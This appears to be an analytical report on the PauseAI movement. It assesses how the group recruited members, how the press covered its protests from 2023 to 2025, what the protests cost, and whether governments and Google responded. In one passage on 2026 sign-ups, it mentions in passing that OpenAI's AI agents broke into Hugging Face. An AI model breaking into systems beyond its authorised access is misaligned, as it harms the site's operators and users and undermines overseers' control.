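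Until 2026, PauseAI Global had little ability to check whether its members had come from protests. That year it introduced Activoice, a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that the first campaign "gave us our first actual participation numbers", and that PauseAI had no way of tracking them before. They may have meant only participation in email campaigns. But they also said that a proper contact database was still being set up, so PauseAI Global probably could not have traced someone who was a member in 2024 back to a particular protest.

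The first campaign, about a summit in India, involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of emails. Those emails could have come from a few hundred people, since one supporter can write to several politicians.

### What brought people in

There is no known count of people who joined PauseAI because of a protest. The organisers mostly explain the movement's growth in other ways. Miller expects progress in AI to be the main driver. He values PauseAI's high ranking in search results because it helps people who become worried find the group without volunteers having to persuade them. Da Rui and Fournes expect recruitment to come through friends and colleagues.

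They cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a risky civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in being more likely to know other participants and to have organised before. If PauseAI works the same way, a protest will mostly attract people who already know somebody there. The San Francisco participant who recognised about 80% of the crowd in October 2023 fits this pattern. So does a man who had already met Miller and was a friend of da Rui's when he went to his first protest in February 2026.

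There is better evidence that conferences led to new chapters than that protests did. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended PauseCon Brussels in February 2026, and da Rui and Fournes say that some of them founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks. This is more convincing than a general claim of momentum because it identifies a specific chapter, founded soon after the conference. But people who travel to another country for two days of training in organising are already keen, and some of them would probably have started a group anyway.

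PauseAI says a German local group begins when a local leader comes forward, often from an existing AI safety group, and an experienced volunteer travels to the city to help with flyers and a first event. This process does not involve a protest. In Britain, new local groups are supposed to advertise protests and help people get to them. So local groups often form before the protests and bring people to them.

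The clearest sign of what drives sign-ups comes from late summer 2026, when they rose around the time of two events. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Formosa Deportiva reports that volunteer sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week, which implies about 50 a week before. That earlier rate agrees with the 200 a month in the funding appeal, though both figures come from PauseAI. In September, sign-ups reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

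PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the same week, according to that report, so the protests could have contributed. They are unlikely to be the main reason, because in London support rose before the demonstration. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) describes a demonstration at Downing Street on 15 September that followed two weeks of surging support. Miller told Foot that the message had suddenly clicked after Coxon's warning. Foot also wrote that "tens of thousands" had signed up within days. This cannot mean volunteers if the weekly total was 681, and may refer to petition signatures or a mailing list.

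News may have mattered less in 2023 to 2025, when there was no single shock on this scale. But PauseAI timed each international protest day to a government summit, so there was more AI news than usual on those days. Somebody who joined in February 2025 might have seen a protest, read about the Paris summit, heard a podcast or searched for a way to help. A rise in sign-ups in the week of the summit could have come from any of these.

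Sign-up counts by day and city would help a lot in separating these causes. A protest should raise sign-ups mainly in the city where it happens and only from that day on, while national news should raise them everywhere at once. February 2025 would be a good test, because groups planned protests in London and Berlin but not in Manchester or Munich. A podcast or a change in search rankings would probably produce no local pattern in sign-ups, but website logs could show which page people came from. To isolate the effect of a conference, PauseAI would need to compare its protests in June 2025 and February 2026 with one that had no conference nearby.

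Asking people on the sign-up form how they heard of PauseAI would take less work, though people often misremember this and may have joined for several reasons. Printing a different link on each protest's flyers would avoid relying on memory. PauseAI would then need to check who was still active three months later, because a protest that recruits almost nobody could still be worth holding if volunteers who protest together are less likely to stop taking part.

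## What the press reported

There are eight known reports by journalists who attended, or very probably attended, a PauseAI protest between 2023 and 2025. They cover six protests, none known to have drawn more than about 60 people, so PauseAI got a lot of press for its size. But three of the eight appeared in one group of London local papers, which includes the Islington Tribune, the Westminster Extra and the Camden New Journal.

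The press covered PauseAI's protests from the start. Camden New Journal's *Watch out! The robots are coming* reported on the picket at Google DeepMind in May 2023 and ran an AI-made picture of a Terminator-style robot editing the Tribune. The text was more serious, and quoted a warning that social media had already brought polarisation, addiction and a loss of trust, and that the new AI systems could be far more powerful. The only known report of the May 2024 protest in San Francisco is KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause*. Business Insider covered the June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind.

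The table leaves out reposts, interviews with PauseAI's founder and articles by PauseAI itself.

| Protest | Reporter at the scene, or very probably there | Previews and other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2023 | none known | Camden New Journal (local) |
| Microsoft in Brussels, May 2023 | Volpicelli for Politico (international) | Euronews (international) |
| Altman's London talk, May 2023 (unofficial) | Kahn for Fortune (international); Vincent for The Verge (technology) | Express (national) |
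| Meta, September 2023 (unofficial) | none known | IEEE Spectrum and DailyAI (technology) |
| International protest day, October 2023 | none known | Foot's preview (local) |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Rowley for the Islington Tribune (local) | New Scientist (international) |
| OpenAI, February 2024 | VentureBeat (technology) | Bloomberg, NHK World, NewsBytes and BNN (international); The Decoder, ReadWrite and Futurism (technology) |
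| International protest day, May 2024 | Gordon for TIME (international); Reynolds for Wired (technology); KQED (regional) | DailyAI and ReadWrite (technology) |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Valentine Jones (local) | Swan's preview in The Age (regional) |
| Google DeepMind, June 2025 | Loubser for the Islington Tribune (local) | Foot's preview (local); Business Insider (international) |

Many outlets in the last column, such as Bloomberg and Euronews, are listed only on PauseAI's own pages, which do not show whether a reporter attended. Fortune wrote about Google's promises again in August 2025, when Nolan covered a letter from British politicians, but that article is coverage of the letter more than of the protest.

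### PauseAI's list of its coverage

The fullest version of PauseAI's press page has 23 entries of different kinds under international coverage. PauseAI labels some of them more clearly than others.

| What the entry is | Outlets | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Article by PauseAI itself | TIME | 1 |
| Interview, profile or article on another subject | Wired (2023), ComputerWorld, InfoSecurity Magazine | 3 |
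| Altman's London talk, with an unofficial protest outside | The Verge, Fortune | 2 |
| Brussels protest, May 2023 | Politico, Euronews | 2 |
| OpenAI protest, February 2024 | Bloomberg, ReadWrite, VentureBeat, NewsBytes, BNN, NHK World, Futurism | 7 |
| Protest day, May 2024 | Wired, DailyAI, ReadWrite | 3 |
| No description | CryptoRank, Le Monde, TodayVille, Business Insider, Corporate Crime Reporter | 5 |

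Only three of the 23 items are known to be first-hand reports from an official PauseAI protest: Politico's, VentureBeat's and Wired's from May 2024. Including the unofficial protest adds two more, from The Verge and Fortune. Some of the other outlets may also have sent reporters, but PauseAI's descriptions are too short to tell.

The list also leaves out one of the best reports, Gordon's article for TIME, which had a head count, three interviews and a photograph. The only TIME entry, at the top of the list, is the opinion piece, which PauseAI labels an "Article we wrote".

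A later version of PauseAI's page gives headlines, which help identify the entries that have no description. The headlines run in roughly the reverse order of the older list. If they correspond to the entries in that list, the Business Insider entry is an article about an OpenAI co-founder who thought AGI needed "reasonable limits", and is unrelated to the June 2025 protest.

Most of the British entries on the list are about protests, but four of the six come from the same group of local papers. Two of these four may be the same article. The caption under the Camden New Journal's robot picture mentions the Tribune, so the two papers probably shared their report of the first DeepMind picket.

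Most of the ten Dutch and Belgian entries are interviews, talks or debates, and PauseAI does not describe any of them as a protest report. The page also links to two collections of podcasts and talks, each with more than twenty appearances. PauseAI's spokespeople probably had far more time to explain themselves in podcasts than in protest reports. Some hosts may have invited them because they had read about a protest, but nobody seems to have recorded how the hosts found PauseAI.

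### How reporters described the protests

Volpicelli's Politico report from Brussels is about 630 words long, with 18 words on PauseAI's two demands. Over a quarter of the report covers the protesters and their backgrounds, particularly Joep Meindertsma, including his age, his software firm and why he left it for a while. Meindertsma said that most members worked in technology or had a background in AI safety. Volpicelli twice called the group small and once called the demonstration puny, and the headline described the group as "rag-tag".

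Volpicelli gave Microsoft's reply about twice as many words as PauseAI's demands. The company said it was optimistic about AI and that everyone who builds or uses it must do so responsibly, but it did not address a treaty or a halt. Volpicelli quoted no critic of PauseAI. He noted that Elon Musk had called for a moratorium and that members of the European Parliament wanted an international conference, so the article presented the demands as less odd than the protesters.

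The article explains very little of the risk argument. Meindertsma said that progress in AI was outpacing progress in "alignment", but the article does not explain that word or why the successors to chatbots might kill people.

Gordon's TIME report does much better, using more than a quarter of its roughly 820 words to explain the danger. It says that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every task, and that experts don't understand how existing systems work inside, so they could misjudge how stronger ones would behave. The details focus more on weapons, because Gordon relied on a report commissioned by the US government that warned of an arms race and large-scale accidents. PauseAI's argument is mainly about losing control of AI, which Gordon mentions more briefly.

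About a third of the article goes to the three protesters the reporter quoted, and roughly a ninth to the demands and the list of countries. She described the London crowd in half a sentence. She included no reply from the government department the protesters stood outside, or from any company. Yann LeCun, the only critic in the article, had made his remark to Wired five months earlier, so he was not responding to the protest.

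Wired's report of the same London protest, as reposted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, opens with a joke at the protesters' expense. The group of "mostly young men" is rehearsing a chant for safe AI and gets stuck on when they want it. Someone suggests "Later?", and the group huddles and picks another chant. Wired described PauseAI as petitioning companies, although the protest targeted ministers. The headline was about the activists' disagreement over tactics.

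The magazine had already profiled the founder, Meindertsma, in *Safety First* (Meaker, 2023), which opened with him saying over Zoom that he cried every other day. The introduction called the warnings of groups like his "far-fetched, but not that far-fetched". PauseAI lists the article as being about "PauseAI and the protests", but it starts with his distress, which a reader could easily remember better than his proposal.

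Loubser was kinder to the protesters at Google DeepMind in June 2025. She let them explain their fears about extinction, regulation and jobs, and included a reply from Google that avoided the accusation. But she made PauseAI's case sound stronger than it was. She listed "full transparency including government involvement" among the promises made in Seoul, whereas the companies had promised only to explain how governments were involved, if at all. A reader could have concluded that Google was obliged to have a government test each model.

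Some outlets made the crowds sound large. In headlines that PauseAI collected from February 2024, protesters "surround" OpenAI's office and "swarm" its headquarters, though VentureBeat reported only dozens of people. Four of the six headlines known to be about that protest mention the Pentagon or military work. This was fair, because PauseAI had asked OpenAI to drop its military client, but people who read only the headlines would not have learned that the group also wanted a halt to frontier training.

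Critics' arguments were most detailed in coverage of the protest at Meta, which was about publishing model weights. IEEE Spectrum and DailyAI both gave the case for openness. In the known reports, nobody argues in comparable detail against PauseAI's main demand, a treaty to pause training, even though there are obvious objections, such as the difficulty of verifying it in China.

### Copies, previews and borrowed totals

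Some articles about the May 2024 protests reused TIME's reporting. *Protesters Worldwide are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024), on the website of LeadingAge Ohio, an association for elderly-care providers, reproduces TIME's text and adds a line saying that protesters "believe the companies are acting immorally". That line fits Gideon Futerman's speech but poorly summarizes what the others said. ReadWrite also used TIME's description of the crowd.

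Other sites also reused Wired's report. Slashdot reposted part of it, and Karmactive's *PauseAI Protests Erupt Globally, Calling for Halt on Advanced AI Development* (2024) copied its description of PauseAI almost word for word. Including the two originals, six articles came from two reporters, who were both reporting from outside the same London building. Karmactive also lists protests in Rome and Ottawa, but it probably took those from another source too, so its article is weak evidence that anyone protested there.

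Copies of TIME's coverage can reach people who might not otherwise read its technology pages, such as a care-home manager in Ohio, but they don't independently confirm what happened. Notices printed in advance don't either. insideHPC announced the Meta protest under the headings who, what, where, when and why, and described the participants as "Concerned citizens". That is an organiser's press release, which shows what the protest demanded but not whether anyone came.

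Reporters also had to rely on organisers for information about protests in other countries, and the organisers' totals varied. *The International PauseAI Protest* (Miller, Elmore and joepio, 2023) announced protests in seven countries that October (joepio is Meindertsma's username). Other announcements for the same day gave six and eight, so a journalist on a deadline could have printed any of these figures in good faith.

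### Why some protests got more attention

In their 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, organisers da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI generates press coverage to promote the idea that AI could be catastrophic. Some protests did receive a lot of coverage for their size. For example, TIME and Wired both sent a reporter to a protest of about 20 people.

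The number of protesters does not seem to have affected press coverage much. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the London march of February 2026, which drew about 300 people. That march was about fifteen times as large as a 2024 protest of 20 people, but it did not get fifteen times as much coverage. If PauseAI had wanted only articles, gathering bigger crowds would have been an inefficient way to get them.

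In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview with The Inside View, Elmore compared the two protests she had organised in San Francisco in autumn 2023. She put the crowd at the Meta protest at 25, the only known count for that event, and said the press interest was almost more than she could handle. The other protest, in October, drew more people but fewer journalists, even though she had prepared for more press.

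Elmore suspected that many journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta and that the protest gave them an occasion. They asked her about other ways the company had angered people. A protest outside a company also has an obvious villain and complaint. In October, by contrast, her group was in a San Francisco park, in solidarity with people in other cities, over a summit in another country. She also thought the novelty might have worn off, and said, "I have not cracked what makes the media interested."

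She said this was part of the reason for choosing OpenAI next. The February 2024 protest has seven entries on PauseAI's list, more than any other. This gives her theory some support, but OpenAI was also the most famous AI company in the world and had just changed its policy on military uses. The May protest in London is a counterexample, since it was about a summit in Seoul and still attracted TIME and Wired.

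AI was already in the news during most of the well-covered protests. Volpicelli mentioned that Google's chief executive was in Brussels the same week and that Sam Altman was touring Europe. The reporters at University College London had come to hear Altman, and KQED's headline led with OpenAI's announcement. Many of these outlets would have published something about AI on those days without the protests, so the protests may have added only a few paragraphs and a photograph to existing stories.

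A few paragraphs in a news story can still matter if they raise an objection the story would otherwise leave out, though they may not change anything. *Go Mobilize*, which compared AI protests with protests against genetically modified crops, concluded that the AI protests lacked political allies and that, in the short run, this outweighed the reasons for optimism.

### The $2,000 protests

The day after the October 2023 protest, an organiser defended its cost in the comments under *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. The commenter wrote that the San Francisco protest and the Meta one had each cost about $2,000, "if you don't count my salary", and already considered them "pretty successful" at that price. The commenter was almost certainly Elmore, who says in the interview that she organised both protests and who had announced the Meta one under her own name in *Protest against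 Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023).

Someone replied that most of the cost was the protesters' time, since many of them could earn $100 an hour or more, and put the realistic cost above $10,000. At $100 an hour, two hours for 30 to 40 people would come to $6,000 to $8,000. Elmore's $2,000 would bring the total to $8,000 to $10,000, excluding travel and preparation. Another commenter thought weekend hours were worth about half as much as working hours, which would lower the total to between $5,000 and $6,000.

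Whether to count this time at all is debatable. One participant said he had worked less because of the protest and found it more tiring than an average hour of work. Another would have paid to go because the experience meant so much to him. Elmore answered that she had said "financially cheap" on purpose, and that the unpaid effort made a protest effective. She doubted that the protest had seriously kept anyone but her from doing something else.

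That last remark is a strong reason to include her salary in the cost. If organising these protests was her main work for several weeks, her time could easily have cost more than the $2,000. Salary would be the main expense for a donor deciding whether to fund an organiser.

The benefits are even less certain. Two independent articles about the Meta protest are known, or about $1,000 per article on Elmore's figure. She remembered much more interest, and there were probably other articles. No press report of the October protest in San Francisco is known. Elmore called that protest a success before most coverage could have appeared, since by her account most articles about the Meta protest came out over the two weeks after it. She made more modest claims in a later interview. She promised to publish a review of the short-term results of both protests, but none is known.

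### Pictures and the audience afterwards

In the same discussion, an organiser posted a two-minute video and wrote that most people who hear the message hear it "well after the protest", through pictures and clips. This is very plausible because a widely shared post or a single magazine article could reach more people than the few thousand who may have passed the San Francisco protest.

A photograph of a protest may not convey the protesters' argument. The sign in Gordon's photograph reads "THE HUMAN RACE IS RUSSIAN ROULETTE", from which a reader can tell that the man holding it is frightened, but not what he wants governments to do. The orange shirts that Elmore's group wore in October got "a little more internet attention", in her words, while newspapers were less interested than before.

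The Decoder used a picture from the wrong protest, and Karmactive took its photograph from PauseAI's Facebook page. Once editors have such pictures, they can use them for any story about people worrying about AI. This gives the group free publicity between protests, but readers may remember a crowd with placards and never learn about the treaty.

PauseAI does not seem to have published view counts for its videos, or any survey of people before and after they watched one. Wired's article apparently drew 170 comments on Slashdot, one of the few public signs of an audience. But Slashdot's readers are mostly people already interested in technology, and the number of comments doesn't distinguish support from mockery. A simple way to learn more would have been to show some people a protest clip and others a short written case for a pause, then ask both groups a week later what PauseAI wanted and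 whether they agreed.

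## What officials and companies did afterwards

PauseAI and its British chapter link their work to several decisions by governments and companies, from Britain's announcement of the first AI summit to Google DeepMind's handling of a new model. Such a link is convincing only if the decision happened, came after the protest and has no better explanation. It is more convincing if the people who made the decision mentioned the protest, though their silence doesn't count for much because officials rarely give protesters credit. Many PauseAI protests drew twenty people or fewer, while company heads, famous scientists and allied governments were talking to the same officials, so timing alone doesn't show that a protest influenced a decision.

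### The summit and the "5 weeks"

On its page about summits, PauseAI says that Britain announced the first AI safety summit "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". PauseAI does not say that the protest caused the announcement, but readers will probably assume it did.

The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is dated 7 June, 19 days after PauseAI's first picket began at Google DeepMind on 19 May and 15 days after the Brussels protest. The protests therefore did not begin five weeks before the announcement. PauseAI may have counted the five weeks from its own founding, which was also in May.

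The true gap, under three weeks, makes it harder to believe that protest influenced the summit, even though it makes a more striking story. Governments rarely plan a summit that quickly. By 7 June, British officials had collected supportive statements from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was due to discuss AI with President Biden that day.

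The outcome matched what PauseAI's protesters had asked for in San Francisco and Brussels, where they called for a summit. The London picket, in King's Cross, asked for a moratorium, and only two people seem to have attended. British officials may have read Politico's report from Brussels, but there is no evidence that they did.

Several bigger events that spring could explain the decision:

- **March:** thousands of people signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause.
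- **May:** leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed AI in Hiroshima and, by the British account, all wanted a shared approach.
- **May:** Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and his technology secretary held a round table with senior AI leaders.
- **30 May:** hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

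The UK government cited all of these except the March letter, and did not mention protesters. It also had commercial reasons to host the summit. It advertised an AI industry that contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people, and argued that leaving the European Union let Britain act faster. Britain would very probably have held the summit even if PauseAI had never existed.

The same announcement said the foreign secretary would convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July. PauseAI picketed the Foreign Office on 13 and 18 July, but the meeting had been public knowledge for five weeks before the first picket. The protests therefore did not bring the meeting about, though the protesters could have hoped to influence what ministers said there.

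### A resignation two days after a protest

On 13 May 2024, a protester outside OpenAI's San Francisco office held a sign telling staff to quit and trust their conscience. Two days later, Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned. The timing was much closer than for the summit, and he did exactly what the protester had urged, but this is little evidence that the protest influenced him.

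Leike explained on X on 17 May why he had left OpenAI, and did not mention the protesters. He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought safety had come second to new products, and said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

Leike's disagreement with OpenAI was older than the protest, so the dozen people who attended could not have caused it. He and the protesters were probably both reacting to OpenAI's hurry to release more powerful products, which makes it unsurprising that they acted in the same week.

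PauseAI often protests just before summits or when a company is in the news. Something relevant will nearly always happen within a few weeks of such a protest, whether or not the protest influenced it.

### What the protesters asked of Seoul and Paris

According to PauseAI, some ministers were not planning to attend the Seoul summit, so its first request beforehand was that they go. Its other requests, for Seoul and later for Paris, were about treaties.

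| Summit | What protesters asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | ministers should attend | ministers met in Seoul, with lower attendance than at Bletchley Park |
| Seoul, May 2024 | treaty talks towards a pause | no treaty talks; voluntary promises by 16 companies and a statement by 27 countries |
| Paris, February 2025 | work towards treaties on the most serious risks | an agreement on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, which Britain and the United States refused to sign |
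| Paris, February 2025 | plans for international enforcement bodies | none known |

No minister is known to have decided to go to Seoul because of the protests. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that attendance was down from Bletchley Park, though the same governments joined the first day's online session.

The most relevant result for PauseAI was probably a network of AI safety institutes. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement that their institutes intended to cooperate, and Japan, South Korea and Canada announced new ones. The network looks a little like the international agency PauseAI proposed, but the institutes only test models and cannot forbid a training run. Britain and the United States had announced the first two institutes at Bletchley Park, so the idea was already government policy when the protesters gathered in May.

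The protesters had not asked for the promises that companies made in Seoul, and PauseAI was unimpressed by them, pointing out that companies had ignored earlier ones. But the promises helped the campaign more than anything else agreed in Seoul, because they gave PauseAI UK something to hold Google to a year later.

PauseAI's protests started three days before the Paris summit opened, too late to change its agenda. After the Seoul summit, French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. President Emmanuel Macron had described a "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, and CSIS expected these to be more prominent than safety.

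British policy moved away from PauseAI's aims in the same month. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which critics saw as narrowing its remit. According to TIME, there were also reports that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI to move closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. The twenty people who protested in Parliament Square are unlikely to have caused either decision, but a campaign that claimed credit for every decision that followed its protests would also have to accept responsibility for these.

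### The letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI UK had more success with an open letter to Hassabis, which it published on 29 August 2025, two months after the protest in King's Cross. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) is about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released in March without a safety report. It accuses the company of breaking a promise made in Seoul to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in its testing.

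The letter rejects Google's defence that the release was experimental, on the grounds that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". It also reminds Hassabis that he said AGI might arrive within five years, and ends with the same three demands as the protest.

The letter is a little unfair in saying that only a "minimal" model card appeared after a month, with no substantive detail about external evaluations. TIME reports that on 28 April Google added a 17-page document describing specific evaluations, which had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The letter also omits Google's longer June report. But the April document did not name the outside testers, so the letter's main complaint was still valid.

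PauseAI UK lists 63 politicians as signatories of the letter, while TIME and Nolan reported 60 on the day it was published. The last three may have signed after PauseAI UK showed the letter to journalists.

| Where the signatories sat | Number |
|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 |
| House of Lords, including two bishops | 22 |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 |
| Welsh Parliament | 7 |

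The group had little money, but the list included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, told TIME that Google was behaving like a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

The letter had less support in the Commons, where laws on AI would need a majority. Fourteen MPs signed, about 2% of the total, including all four Green MPs and all four from Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. Only three of about 400 Labour MPs signed, although Labour was in government and had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. The letter does not ask for a pause, PauseAI's main demand, so signing it did not endorse one, and even a politician who wanted AI companies to grow faster could have signed in good conscience.

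PauseAI UK says its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. This is a plausible way to persuade an MP, who has a reason to answer a constituent. Members of the Lords have no constituents, so someone must have approached them in another way.

### What Google revealed

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told both TIME and Nolan at Fortune that the company was fulfilling its public commitments. The spokesperson said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers".

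Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release on 25 March, though the statement could easily be read to mean that AISI had tested the model before the public could use it. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

This was new, since Google had avoided the question in April and again after the June protest.

| | Protest, 30 June 2025 | Open letter, 29 August 2025 |
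|---|---|---|
| Who took part | about 60 protesters | 63 politicians and four civil society organisations |
| Demands | definition of deployment, timeline, names of testers | the same |
| Google's reply | it would continue to "evolve" its testing and reporting | it was fulfilling its commitments, and AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 |
| New information | none | AISI had access only after release; names of three other testers |

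Google's disclosure is the best-documented result of any PauseAI campaign up to the end of 2025. Google made it immediately after the letter, to a journalist who was writing about the letter. It met part of one demand, though only for a model that had been out for five months. Google is not known to have accepted PauseAI UK's definition of deployment or to have published a timeline for future reports. TIME's reporter deserves some of the credit, because Google's prepared statement had left out when AISI received the model.

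The street protest's contribution is harder to judge. The protest and the letter made the same case, and PauseAI UK may have found it easier to write to politicians after two months of explaining the argument to volunteers and local reporters. Some of the people who emailed their MPs may also have attended the June protest in King's Cross. But the letter does not mention the protest, and neither do TIME or Nolan. The six politicians PauseAI UK quotes beside the letter talk about transparency and broken promises, which they could have learned about from an email. PauseAI UK could partly settle this by asking the signatories whether they had heard of the protest before signing.

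### Early access to Gemini 3 Pro

PauseAI UK also notes that Google gave AISI access to Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it, a couple of months after the letter. As with the 2023 summit, it gives the order of events and leaves readers to infer a connection.

The connection is more believable this time because Google had just admitted to a national magazine that the government's testers had received the previous model late. Doing the same again would have embarrassed the company and given the letter's signatories an obvious reason to complain.

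Google also had other reasons to involve AISI. According to Fortune (2025), it had already given AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, so AISI's late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been an exception. Journalists and governance experts had criticised the missing report since April, well before PauseAI protested. AISI was also testing many companies' models, more than 30 by December 2025 according to the minister responsible for AI. And Gemini 3 Pro was a new generation, which Google might have wanted to test more thoroughly than an update anyway.

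Google is not known to have mentioned the letter when it gave AISI access. The most useful missing fact is when Google and AISI agreed to that access. If they agreed before 29 August, the letter cannot have been the reason. PauseAI UK's case would be much stronger if Google first offered access in September. The letter may have made early testing somewhat more likely, and any effect of the street protest was probably smaller.

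Some AI company heads called for a slower pace in September 2026. Amodei did so in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman agreed with him. None of them is known to have credited protesters.

### The debate in Westminster Hall

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety for about an hour and a half in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the subject. Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, includes the debate, and the website Parallel Parliament (2025) republishes the full text.

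Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked PauseAI UK, which has no evidence of this kind for the summit. Mohamed, who had signed the letter in August, named Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI among the people who had helped him prepare. He also encouraged all MPs to read the briefing that PauseAI had sent them.

PauseAI UK says that it proposed the debate, helped to organise it and drafted some of the speeches. Mohamed's thanks make this believable, but they do not show who first had the idea or which speeches PauseAI UK drafted. Only two of the 14 MPs who signed the letter, Mohamed and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, spoke in the debate, although PauseAI UK says that "several" did.

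Lake came closest to PauseAI's position. He called for a global prohibition on superintelligence until people can understand and control it, and wanted Britain to bring the United States and China to a new safety summit. He worried that the later summits, including Paris, had put economic growth ahead of safety. He cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in support of the prohibition, but did not mention PauseAI.

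Mohamed warned that AI could end the human species, but he asked for an AI bill and perhaps a parliamentary committee on AI. Shockat Adam, another independent, said the question was not whether to halt AI's progress but how to make it safe. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP who had not signed the letter, asked for compulsory evaluation of frontier models before release. She also doubted the government's view that AI companies were keeping to international agreements, the subject of the letter. PauseAI's briefing may have prompted this, though Dodds had already been asking ministers written questions about AI.

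Most of the other speakers were worried about present-day harms, such as scams, fake sexual images, chatbots that give dangerous advice to children, and the use of novelists' work without payment. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described an AI copy of himself that he had built for constituents and then shut down because it made more work. PauseAI UK had helped to get AI safety onto that afternoon's agenda, but much of the 90-minute debate was about harms other than the risk the group cares about most.

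At least one other group was also interested in the debate. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, noticed people in the public gallery from Control AI, which also campaigns on extinction risk.

The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, said it was naive at best, and dangerous at worst, to think that hostile states would observe international protocols on AI. PauseAI could reply that its proposal would rely on chip tracking and inspections as well as trust, but nobody made that point in the debate. Lake had said earlier, however, that a prohibition would work only if the United States and China joined.

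The minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not promise an AI bill. He said the government did not speculate on legislation and that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. MPs ended the debate by agreeing to a non-binding statement that they had "considered AI safety". According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, no speaker mentioned a street protest.

PauseAI UK says the debate put it in a strong position to work with MPs on amendments to a cyber security bill. One of its proposals would create a way to tell AISI about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. PauseAI UK sent written evidence to the committee studying the bill, but Parliament is not known to have adopted any of its amendments.

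### Meetings with politicians

No official is known to have granted a meeting or written a reply because of a PauseAI street protest between 2023 and 2025. The replies on record are statements that company press offices gave to reporters, such as Microsoft's in 2023 and Google's in 2025.

PauseAI has met many politicians in other ways. Its German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the German parliament. In February 2026, PauseAI and Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the European Parliament, co-hosted a conference there. Eight members attended, by PauseAI's count. Some of the volunteers have since met their own representatives.

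Brando Benifei, one of the speakers, had led the Parliament's work on the EU's AI law. PauseAI's leaders say the conference led him to suggest conditional limits on developing AI beyond certain levels of capability. Such limits would be a step towards a pause. PauseAI UK's description of what seems to be the same speech is more modest. It says he argued that a code of practice under the law could also cover models that companies use internally. He may have said both, but a rule about using a finished model would not stop anyone from training a larger one.

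Another member, Saskia Bricmont, told PauseAI at the conference that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. PauseAI's leaders see her comment as proof of the gap in public support that they are trying to fill. It is good evidence that at least one sympathetic politician considers how much support a position has, though asking for more is also a polite way to avoid a commitment.

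Bricmont's answer suggests that nearly three years of protests had not yet provided that support. She represents Belgium, where the only PauseAI protest with a known head count had drawn five people. Her answer doesn't show that street protests are the best way to provide the support, since letters from voters or an opinion poll might also have satisfied her.
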